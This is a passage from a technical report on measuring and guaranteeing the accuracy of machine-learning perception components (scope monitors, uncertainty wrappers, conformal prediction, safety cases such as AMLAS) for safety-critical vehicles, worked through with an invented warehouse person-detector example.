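In six of the twelve flights, the researchers deliberately exceeded the limits on height, speed or camera angle. They recorded 6,993 pictures and labelled a random sample of 587. In the whole sample, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the pictures taken inside the operational design domain (ODD), it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct.

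The improvement is large, but its size depends on how many flights the researchers made outside the ODD. The comparison also shows the difference in accuracy between the two sets of pictures, not q, which depends on how many departures from the ODD the monitor misses. Even a perfect monitor, with a q of zero, would not catch the 13% of people that the network missed inside the ODD, so a low u has to come from the component itself.

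For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. All the flight conditions were within their limits, so only the picture could reveal the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) hardly changed. But the edge measurement was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a simple threshold would separate the two cases. This was one artificial fault on one flight, and a smeared lens might leave more edges intact.

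Torens and colleagues did not connect the monitor to the autopilot, so a pilot would have had to respond to its warnings. They also note that an automatic response may switch on and off repeatedly when a system is near a limit. For example, a warehouse vehicle in an aisle with about 150 lux could repeatedly slow down and speed up. The makers could prevent this by letting the vehicle resume normal speed only above 170 lux.

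EASA's aviation guidance, as quoted by Torens and colleagues, includes the objective that applicants should design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution in which the component's "performance is guaranteed".

Some conditions are much harder to measure. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes an ODD for a production hall that limits people's walking speed to 1.6 m/s. A monitor could check a person's speed only after a sensor had detected that person. The limit on occlusion in the warehouse is hard to check for the same reason.

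### Departures visible only in the picture

If no separate sensor can measure a condition, developers can try to detect unusual inputs from the picture or from the model's response to it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection because it looks for inputs that differ from the training data. The term covers several kinds of problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates them using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may not have been learned because there were too few training pictures. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of the training settings the developers chose.

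In the u + q bound, only the Chinese sign counts towards q. Errors on the two European signs occur inside the scope, so they count towards u, and a test on representative data should include them. A monitor that catches some of these errors is still useful, but the makers should not count catching them as evidence that the monitor detects departures from the scope.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* tested three types of monitor together on a model that finds runways in pictures from a landing aircraft. It used 2,212 synthetic test pictures and counted an output as wrong if the model missed the runway, marked something else or placed its box too inaccurately.

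1. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the ODD.
2. The second measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in each picture, and rejected pictures with values that were extreme compared with the training data.
3. The third used boxes around values inside the network, much like the monitor that Bensalem and colleagues proposed. It had boxes only for correct detections and rejected everything outside them.

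| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and orientation | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Picture properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

(All figures are shares of the 2,212 pictures.)

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the pictures. Rejecting that many at random would have left errors in 12.0% of the pictures, not much more than the 10.5% with the monitors. About 38% of the outputs the third monitor rejected were wrong, the highest share of any monitor.

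The results also show how pessimistic the u + q bound can be. The bound counts every picture outside the position and orientation limits as an error, but the model was wrong on only about 22% of them, compared with about 20% of the pictures inside the limits. The first monitor still worked as a scope monitor, because it had the exact position and orientation for each picture and could detect every picture outside the limits. In a real aircraft, it would depend on the accuracy of the navigation sensors.

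In a second experiment, the researchers added blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness to the pictures. The monitor for picture properties caught every error under the strongest noise, but only because it rejected every picture. Under a medium level of frosted-glass blur, it reduced the share of pictures with errors from 38.6% to only 32.7%. The monitor for values inside the network was even less effective against strong noise, where it reduced that share from 81.6% to 76.9%.

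*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* considers many rejections acceptable in such conditions because those conditions are rare, but concludes that the monitors reject too much overall for safety-critical use. A false alarm in 31% of ordinary situations would be a serious problem for a warehouse vehicle that slows down at every alarm.

### Statistical distance from the test data

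Another type of monitor examines a group of recent inputs. It compares their distribution with a reference, such as the distribution in the test data, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of reference values up to x and G(x) is the share of recent values up to x. SafeML, a method by Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues, uses statistical distances of this kind to monitor trained models. The Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE) builds on SafeML and replaces its yes-or-no decision with a graded value.

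Suppose half of the pictures in the warehouse test had a brightness below 120, but 80% of the last 100 pictures did. Then D is at least 0.3. If the pictures were independent and the distribution had not changed, D would exceed 0.163 only 1% of the time, so the makers could be confident that the lighting had changed.

This kind of monitor is slow. The camera takes ten pictures per second, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so they are not independent. At one picture per minute, the monitor would need 100 minutes to collect 100 pictures. The vehicle could meet one or two people in that time, so the monitor would do little to reduce q for a sudden departure.

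The monitor is better suited to gradual changes, such as ageing lamps. An average bound depends on the mix of situations, and a large distance is a sign that the mix has changed, even if every condition is still within its permitted range. But the monitor can detect only changes in the properties it measures. If it measures average brightness, for example, it might not detect that all the workers have new hooded coats. A large distance also doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, because the detector may work just as well under the new lamps.

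### Uncertainty wrappers

Instead of only accepting or rejecting an input, a monitor can estimate how likely the model is to be wrong in the current situation. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a method for this at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering. The wrapper is a separate program around the model, so it works with any type of model. Developers build and use it as follows:

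1. They define the failure, such as a missed person, and list input-quality factors that could make it more likely, such as darkness or a dirty lens.
2. They train a decision tree on these factors. The tree divides the scope into groups of situations with similar error rates, called leaves. One leaf might contain dim aisles with people more than 8 m away.
3. They run the model on separate calibration data and calculate an upper limit on the error rate in each leaf.
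4. They add a scope-compliance model, which estimates the probability that the component is outside its scope. For a traffic-sign model trained for Germany, it might check the car's location.
5. In operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and combines its limit with the probability of being outside the scope.

The two parts resemble u and q, but they describe the current situation instead of the average one. The leaves resemble the situations in CUBICS, except that CUBICS gives a central estimate for each situation, while the wrapper gives an upper limit. The vehicle could drive at normal speed when the result was low and slow down when it was high.

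Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an extended uncertainty wrapper on German traffic signs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. A car takes several pictures as it approaches a sign, so they combined the model's answers by majority vote. They also gave the decision tree information about the series, such as how many earlier answers agreed with the current result.

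The data came from 1,307 series of real pictures, with artificial rain, haze, darkness and other disturbances added in realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations. In the test series of ten pictures each, the model misclassified 7.89% of single pictures. Majority voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth picture.

The wrapper's lowest upper limit on the error rate was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and it applied to 65.9% of the cases. The original wrapper, which uses one picture at a time, had a lowest limit more than twice as high, and that limit applied to only about half as many cases. A system that accepted only the cases with the lowest limit would therefore have a much better guarantee than the average suggests, but it would need another way to handle the remaining 34.1%.

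Each leaf needs many calibration cases to support a low limit on its error rate. The researchers required at least 200, but 200 cases without an error support a limit no lower than 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. A limit of 0.72% requires about 960 cases without an error. The 99.9% confidence applies to each leaf separately, so for a tree with 20 leaves, the confidence that all the limits are correct could be as low as 98%.

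These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful here. The calibration data contained 392 series of real pictures, each used 28 times with different disturbances. A damaged sign in one series could therefore cause errors in all 28 versions. The test data had the same structure, so good agreement between predicted and observed errors does not fully remove this doubt.

Groß and colleagues also multiplied the uncertainties of successive pictures, which assumes that the errors are independent. The result was far too optimistic because the same fog or backlight can affect a whole series.

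The experiment used only data from inside the scope and did not include a scope-compliance model. The results therefore support the wrapper's estimates of u but do not test the wrapper's estimate of the probability of being outside the scope.

The method nevertheless appears in a published German specification, DIN SPEC 92005, available since January 2024. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the document contains requirements for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning and uses uncertainty wrappers as an example of how to meet them. Fraunhofer IESE helped to develop the document, so this is not an independent endorsement.

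### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a widely used alternative that also relies on calibration data. In its usual form, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues examined the guarantees of both methods in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023).

A simple version is enough for the warehouse detector. The makers randomly select 999 encounters with a person from inside the scope and record the detector's confidence score for each. They set the threshold for braking at the lowest of these scores. If the next person comes from the same mix of situations, that person's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The chance that it is the lowest, so that the vehicle fails to brake, is one in 1,000. The method guarantees an average accuracy of 99.9% without any assumption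 about how the scores are distributed.

An ordinary test needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support 99.9% at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction seems to need only a third as many because its guarantee is weaker. Its 0.1% miss rate is an average over all the samples of 999 encounters the makers might have drawn. For the threshold they obtained, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%, which is the same limit the zero-failure formula gives for 999 encounters.

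The guarantee is also an average over situations. Crouching people make up 2.5% of the encounters inside the scope. If the detector missed 4% of them and nobody else, its overall miss rate would still be 0.1%.

| | Conformal prediction | Uncertainty wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A set of answers, or a threshold for one answer | An upper limit on the probability of an error |
| Guarantee | The share of correct results, averaged over calibration samples and new cases | An upper limit on the error rate in each leaf, at a stated confidence level |
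| What it can hide | A weak group of situations | Weak situations within a leaf |

Developers can narrow the gap by calibrating a separate threshold for each slice, but each slice then needs its own data. They would need 999 encounters with crouching people instead of the 300 they have. Neither method can guarantee the result for each picture, because a finite sample contains no evidence about most of the pictures the camera could take.

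Both guarantees also require the new cases to resemble the calibration data, so they do not replace a scope monitor. Conformal prediction can help set the monitor's threshold to control false alarms, just as Christensen and colleagues limited the share of ordinary situations that their boundary would exclude. It cannot limit q, because the calibration data comes from inside the scope and cannot be used to estimate how often the monitor would miss a departure.

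### Assumptions that developers cannot check in advance

The makers need a representative sample of departures to limit q before they sell the vehicle. The National Academies consider this a fundamental difficulty. Their finding 3-7 is that machine-learning components, particularly those that detect novel inputs or departures from the operational domain, rely on assumptions that developers cannot check before deployment. The training data has to vary in every important way that novel or out-of-domain inputs will differ from familiar ones.

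A network learns to represent only the features of a picture that help with its training task. If nobody in the training pictures wears a hood, the network may not represent hoods. A picture of a hooded person could then produce ordinary values inside the network, and a monitor that examines those values would not flag the picture.

Testing only partly solves the problem. Developers who can collect examples of a new object will usually add them to the training data, so the object is no longer new to the model. They can hold some examples back to measure how often the monitor detects them, and estimate how this rate improves as they train the monitor on more known novelties. But these estimates are valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones.

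The National Academies consider the domain detector easier to evaluate. Developers can collect examples just outside each limit, and independent teams can each choose which conditions outside the scope to test. In the warehouse, one team might think of dim light and long distances, while another might add steam from a cleaning machine.

The finding applies least to conditions that a separate sensor measures. A light meter, for example, does not depend on what a network has learned, and the makers can test it at every relevant light level. They still have to assume that their list of conditions is complete and that the sensor works. The flight tests show both the benefit and the limitation of such sensors, since the navigation sensors could not have detected the tape on the lens.

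Such sensors would not raise an alarm for new winter coats either. The warehouse scope does not restrict clothing, so any people missed because of the coats count towards u, and the limit from the original test may no longer hold.

The National Academies propose a continuing process in which the system detects novelties, and developers collect data on them and retrain the components. This can protect people in later encounters, but only if the system detects the novelty.

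The makers can also test their assumptions once the vehicles are in use. If they check 3,000 randomly selected encounters and find no undetected departures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.1%. A fleet of 50 vehicles with one encounter per hour each would need 60 hours to record that many. Until then, the owner could run all the vehicles at reduced speed, because the makers would not yet have evidence for q from that warehouse.

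## Case studies and field records: using both figures in a safety argument

The makers of the warehouse vehicle can now state how accurate their detector is, where the figures hold and how often the vehicle might leave its scope without an alarm. An assessor still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe enough. Manufacturers in many industries support this decision with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a hazard, such as hitting a person, and ends with evidence, such as a count of missed people. In between, engineers have to turn a tolerable risk into a requirement on the model, which is the difficult part.

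### AMLAS: from a hazard to evidence

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method for building such an argument. They call it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which run alongside development:

1. Describe the component's role, the surrounding system and the operating environment, and identify the safety requirements that apply to the component.
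2. Translate these requirements into ones that testers can check on a model.
3. Collect data for development, internal testing and verification, and show that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for each decision.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that the developers have not used.
6. Install the model on its final hardware, test it there and monitor it in use.

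Each stage comes with a template for part of the safety case, which the developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. If verification shows that the model does badly in fog, they may have to go back to the third stage and collect more pictures.

The worked example is a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. Analysts first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then estimate how many signs the car passes in that distance, and in how many pictures of each sign the detector has to find it. The example ends up with three requirements:

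- The detector finds a stop sign in at least 95% of the pictures taken within 80 m of one.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of pictures.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

At the second stage, these become a single requirement that the model achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A further requirement extends this to stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and sign obstruction and damage.

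Converting the three original requirements into a single threshold loses information. A detector that found 90% of the signs and never raised a false alarm could score 0.90, although the first safety requirement demands 95%. Paterson and colleagues recognise that developers must show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, but their example does not include the calculation. The makers of the warehouse vehicle would do better to keep separate limits for missed people and false alarms, so that a low rate of one cannot compensate for a high rate of the other.

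AMLAS is stricter about scope. Paterson and colleagues hold that a safety claim can only cover a particular system, role and environment. In their example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in the United Kingdom, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. To check the limit on fog, they increase simulated fog until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that level with the fog they expect in operation. They also repeat the verification on the car's own computer because it stores the model's weights less precisely.

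The example is an illustration without measured results. Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for pedestrians and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications show that engineers can follow the method, but they include no comparison with systems developed differently. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as one of the open questions.

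### A warning system for taxiing aircraft

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through the arithmetic that AMLAS leaves to developers. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network examines 12 pictures from a forward-facing camera, and a simple program confirms the sign if the network has found it in enough of them. The number 12 comes from an earlier study of the same system and depends on the aircraft's taxiing speed (up to 30 knots) and braking power, the pilot's reaction time (3 seconds) and the greatest distance at which the network has to detect a sign (85 m).

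The requirement on the network follows in four steps:

1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also watching for signs. Aviation guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to the machine-learning component.
3. Aircraft encounter two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.
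4. If the program needs six detections to confirm a sign, it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more pictures. With a miss rate of p per picture, the probability of this is

Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

This probability reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement for p at 10%, where the probability of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The 99.98% target for the component thus becomes a 90% target for each picture.

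The result depends on how many detections the program needs. If five were enough, the network could miss the sign in roughly 18% of pictures, but with seven it could miss only roughly 9%. Requiring fewer detections also lets more false ones through. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that the present requirements are therefore too optimistic.

Pai also calculates how much test data the requirement needs. Hoeffding's inequality gives 26,393 independent pictures for a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, which Pai notes is pessimistic. With the exact binomial bound, fewer than 2,000 pictures would show that a network with a 10% miss rate in the test has a true miss rate below 12.4%.

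The larger problem is that 12 pictures of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Pai argues that the formula only sets the requirements, and that developers have to verify them on realistic sequences of pictures. This is sound only if they also verify the failure rate per sign. Suppose the network finds 90% of signs in every picture and never finds the other 10%, perhaps because their paint has faded. It meets the requirement for single pictures but misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. To show by counting that the failure rate per sign is within the limit, the developers would need about 15,000 signs without a failure at 95% confidence.

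The same reasoning would make the warehouse detector look far too good. If the vehicle braked after six detections in 12 pictures and the misses were independent, a detector that missed people in 7.8% of pictures would fail in only about one encounter in 100,000. At one encounter per hour, that would satisfy SIL 1. The makers avoid this error by counting each encounter as one case, however many pictures it includes.

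### Combining an operational profile with local robustness

Developers can also start from a trained model and estimate how often it will fail. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this by combining the operational profile with local robustness (stability under small changes to an input). They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate

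failure probability = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in region i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that region that the model gets wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Choose regions so small that all inputs in one region should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from collected data how often each region occurs.
3. Generate random variations within a region and count the wrong answers.
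4. Add up the results and calculate an upper limit that allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

One labelled picture can provide many test cases, because slightly altered copies have the same correct answer. But for photographs there are far too many regions to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each picture into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from these and test only a sample of regions.

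They applied the method to two vehicles. The first was a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipes and has to recognise six kinds of object. Their hazard analysis showed how misclassifying an object could lead to the robot coming too close to the equipment. They suggested basing the tolerable risk on the record of human divers and remote operators, but warned that such statistics may not exist. They set no numerical target, so the safety argument has no figure to compare with its estimate of the failure probability.

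The second vehicle was a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Dong and colleagues trained one detector normally and another with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures and is meant to improve robustness. The table gives the average precision on test pictures.

| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Parking | 0.982 | 0.821 |
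| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Cross | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One-way | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Mean | 0.988 | 0.801 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability of the underwater robot. On the wheeled robot, it reduced accuracy so much that Dong and colleagues warn it may make a detector less reliable overall. The mean of 0.801 does not show the poor result for one-way signs.

The failure probabilities themselves may be too low. On an artificial data set with two input values, the method estimated a failure probability of 0.49%, but the model got 1.80% of the test cases wrong. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the figures were 0.05% and 2.35%. If the test cases follow the same operational profile, the two figures should roughly agree. One possible cause is that when a region contains no data, the method treats the model's most frequent answer there as correct, so a region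 where the model is consistently wrong counts as nearly faultless. For pictures, another possible cause is that the regions surround images reconstructed from compressed data, which may be easier to classify than the originals.

The published upper limit for the artificial data set, 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, also appears too low, since the published variance and the paper's formula give about 0.88%. Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions and consider some of them hard to justify in practice, including the independence of the estimates for different regions. Developers could use the method to look for weak regions, but a test count is a safer basis for a guaranteed figure.

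### A risk target for a whole car

BMW's engineers started from the risk of the complete vehicle. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework they used to develop the company's first system that allows drivers to take their eyes off the road, and to get it approved by regulators. The system operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

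The framework requires the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, at every level of severity and with an additional safety factor. In an invented example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For each hazardous situation that arises suddenly, such as a car cutting in, engineers calculate

injuries per hour = situations per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury),

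where each probability assumes that the preceding events have happened. They can also use the formula in reverse, to find out how often the system may behave hazardously without exceeding its injury budget.

The warehouse vehicle has one encounter per hour and a miss rate of 0.3%. If one miss in 1,000 injures somebody, the formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. An owner who accepts one injury per million hours would need a miss rate of at most 0.1%. The detector's upper limit of 0.099% would just meet this if the vehicle stayed inside the bounded scope, but its expected miss rate across the whole warehouse is three times the acceptable rate.

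Werling and colleagues use redundant sensors and measure each one separately, because testing only the complete vehicle would take a large fleet and many years. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively, which gives estimated miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The estimated probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car would require about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

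This hundredfold saving, like the one from combining several detectors, depends on the failures being independent. The result is also a central estimate. Replacing the three miss rates with their upper limits at 95% confidence raises it to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Werling and colleagues present independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent performance.

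They also warn that their numerical examples sacrifice some realism for clarity. The paper describes the scope of an approved system, so readers can learn that much from it, but they cannot treat these numbers as the accuracy that supported the system's approval.

### Operating experience as evidence

A product's record in use can also support the safety case. Under proven-in-use rules, a manufacturer can cite earlier operation if the software is identical, the conditions are comparable and somebody has logged the operating hours and failures over a long period. To support the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at 95% confidence, a safety function needs about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Fifty warehouse vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take 18 months to reach this total. The detector alone could not reach it, because the makers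 expect 600 misses a year, but the complete safety function might if a laser scanner stopped the vehicle after most of those misses.

Retraining restarts the count because the new version may miss different people. If the makers retrained the detector every three months, each version would collect only 50,000 hours. If no dangerous failures occurred, those hours would support an upper bound of about six dangerous failures per 100,000 hours, six times the SIL 1 limit. The older record is still evidence about the brakes and the mix of situations in the warehouse. It may also justify some initial confidence in the new version, if the makers can explain why the two versions should behave alike. Paterson and colleagues likewise repeat the last stage of AMLAS whenever developers update a component.

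An accident log is a poor measure of how often a detector misses people. If the fleet's detector misses about 600 people a year and one miss in 1,000 causes an injury, the fleet will average 0.6 injuries a year and have a 55% chance of getting through a year without any. After such a year, the owner might conclude that the detector works perfectly. A useful field record therefore needs a second sensor that identifies people the detector missed, or staff who check a random sample of recordings.

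Field records can also reveal errors that nobody thought to count. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a new hazard. The system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted such a case as correct. Discoveries like this can change the hazard analysis and therefore what counts as an error.

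If the record shows a problem in one place, developers may be able to respond without retraining. Werling and colleagues mention temporarily switching the driving system off on certain stretches of road. This leaves the software unchanged, so developers can keep the record from the remaining roads.

### What the argument loses without each item

Suppose the makers of the warehouse vehicle left out the guaranteed figures and published only the expected accuracy. A competitor's detector might miss 30 of the 300 crouching people inside the scope and nobody else in the 20,000 encounters. Its expected accuracy would be 99.85%, higher than the makers' 99.70%, even though it misses one crouching person in ten. An average guarantee inside the scope would still be about 99.66%, so it would not reveal the problem either. A buyer whose staff often crouch would learn of the problem only from the slice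 bound for crouching people, which would be about 87%.

The makers could instead publish the expected accuracy of each slice, which would expose this weakness but not a lack of evidence. A detector that found all 20 people in a small slice would have a measured accuracy of 100% but a guaranteed accuracy of only 86%. A buyer needs the guaranteed figure, or at least the number of encounters, to see how little evidence the makers have.

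The case for a guarantee applies only if the rest of the system cannot reliably handle the detector's errors. If the system has an independent protective system built to the full SIL, the owner may need only the expected accuracy.

The owner needs the expected figures to plan for false alarms, lost time and total harm. A limit on false alarms is not enough, because the actual rate can be far below it. The stop-sign example permits false detections in up to 1% of pictures. At ten pictures per second, a detector at this limit would produce a false detection every ten seconds, but another could meet the same limit with one a day.

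The guarantee is also misleading as an estimate of harm. An owner who applied the 0.099% limit to all 200,000 encounters in a year would plan for about 200 misses. The expected number is 600, 540 of them outside the guarantee's scope.

Neither figure has a definite meaning without the scope. The same detector is 99.70% accurate in the original warehouse and 99.45% accurate after much of the work has moved to the dim loading bay. A buyer who sees only "99.70%" cannot tell whether it applies to their building, and no one can decide whether a particular miss counts against a guarantee stated without a scope.

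### Whether only system risk should count

An engineer might object that only the vehicle's risk should count, because it is the vehicle that injures people. A vehicle whose detector misses 1% of people can be safe if a laser scanner reliably detects the people it misses, while a vehicle whose detector is 99.99% accurate is dangerous if its brakes are too slow. A fixed minimum accuracy could also lead manufacturers to spend money on the detector when better lamps would prevent more injuries. Paterson and colleagues similarly consider safety a property of the whole system, and the BMW framework sets its acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle.

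The objection is convincing as an argument about when to accept a vehicle, but engineers still need component figures to calculate the vehicle's risk before a large fleet has been driving for years. Werling and colleagues criticise existing automotive standards for being vague about how to break a vehicle-level target down into component performance, and their framework is partly intended to fill that gap.

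Buyers need the component figures too. If the makers published only a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, the owner could not work out how the risk would change after the move to the loading bay. With separate miss rates for encounters inside and outside the scope, the owner can calculate a new miss rate of 0.55% and a risk of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. This assumes that a miss is as likely to cause an injury as before, which the owner would have to check. The figures are also useful if the owner later adds a scanner, since its benefit depends on how many misses there are to catch.

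### A specification for the warehouse detector

The makers could put all three items on one page, as follows. As before, the values are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Component | The fixed version of the detector used in the test, with the vehicle's threshold for braking |
| Error counted | An encounter in which the detector does not report the person |
| Usage scope | Indoor aisles with at least 150 lux, people 1 to 12 m away and at most a quarter hidden, with the other conditions in the scope statement |
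| Expected accuracy | 99.70% over all operation, with 60% of encounters inside the scope and 40% outside |
| Expected accuracy by area | 99.95% inside the scope and 99.33% outside |
| Guaranteed average accuracy | 99.90% inside the scope, at 95% confidence |
| Guaranteed accuracy for crouching people | 98.0% inside the scope |
| Other slices | A minimum for each of the other 19 slices from its own test count, or "no guarantee" |
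| Confidence in the slice bounds | 95% that all the stated minimums are true |
| Expected false alarms | One needless stop per 40 hours |
| Outside the scope | No guaranteed accuracy; the vehicle slows down when the scope monitor raises an alarm |
| Evidence | 20,000 independent encounters with 60 misses, including 12,000 inside the scope with 6 misses |
| Validity | Ends if the makers retrain the detector or change the camera, or if the mix of situations inside the scope changes |

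The average bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the slice bounds together have another 5%, so the confidence that all of them are true is at least 90%. The makers would have to state separately how many departures the scope monitor misses. The page does not claim a SIL, because a SIL also depends on the scanner, controller and brakes.

The guaranteed minimum of 99.90% can be higher than the average of 99.70% because the two headline figures refer to different sets of encounters. For the same set, the guaranteed figure is lower than the measured average, since it allows for sampling error.

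| Encounters | Expected accuracy | Guaranteed average accuracy at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the bounded scope | 99.95% | 99.90% |
| All encounters | 99.70% | 99.63% |

The guaranteed figure on the specification comes from the first row and the main expected figure from the second. The rows differ because of the dim and cluttered places, which account for 54 of the 60 misses. If the owner cleared the aisles and installed better lamps so that the whole warehouse met the scope conditions, and the detector did equally well throughout, its expected accuracy would rise to 99.95%. The guaranteed figure of 99.90% would then be lower than the expected one.
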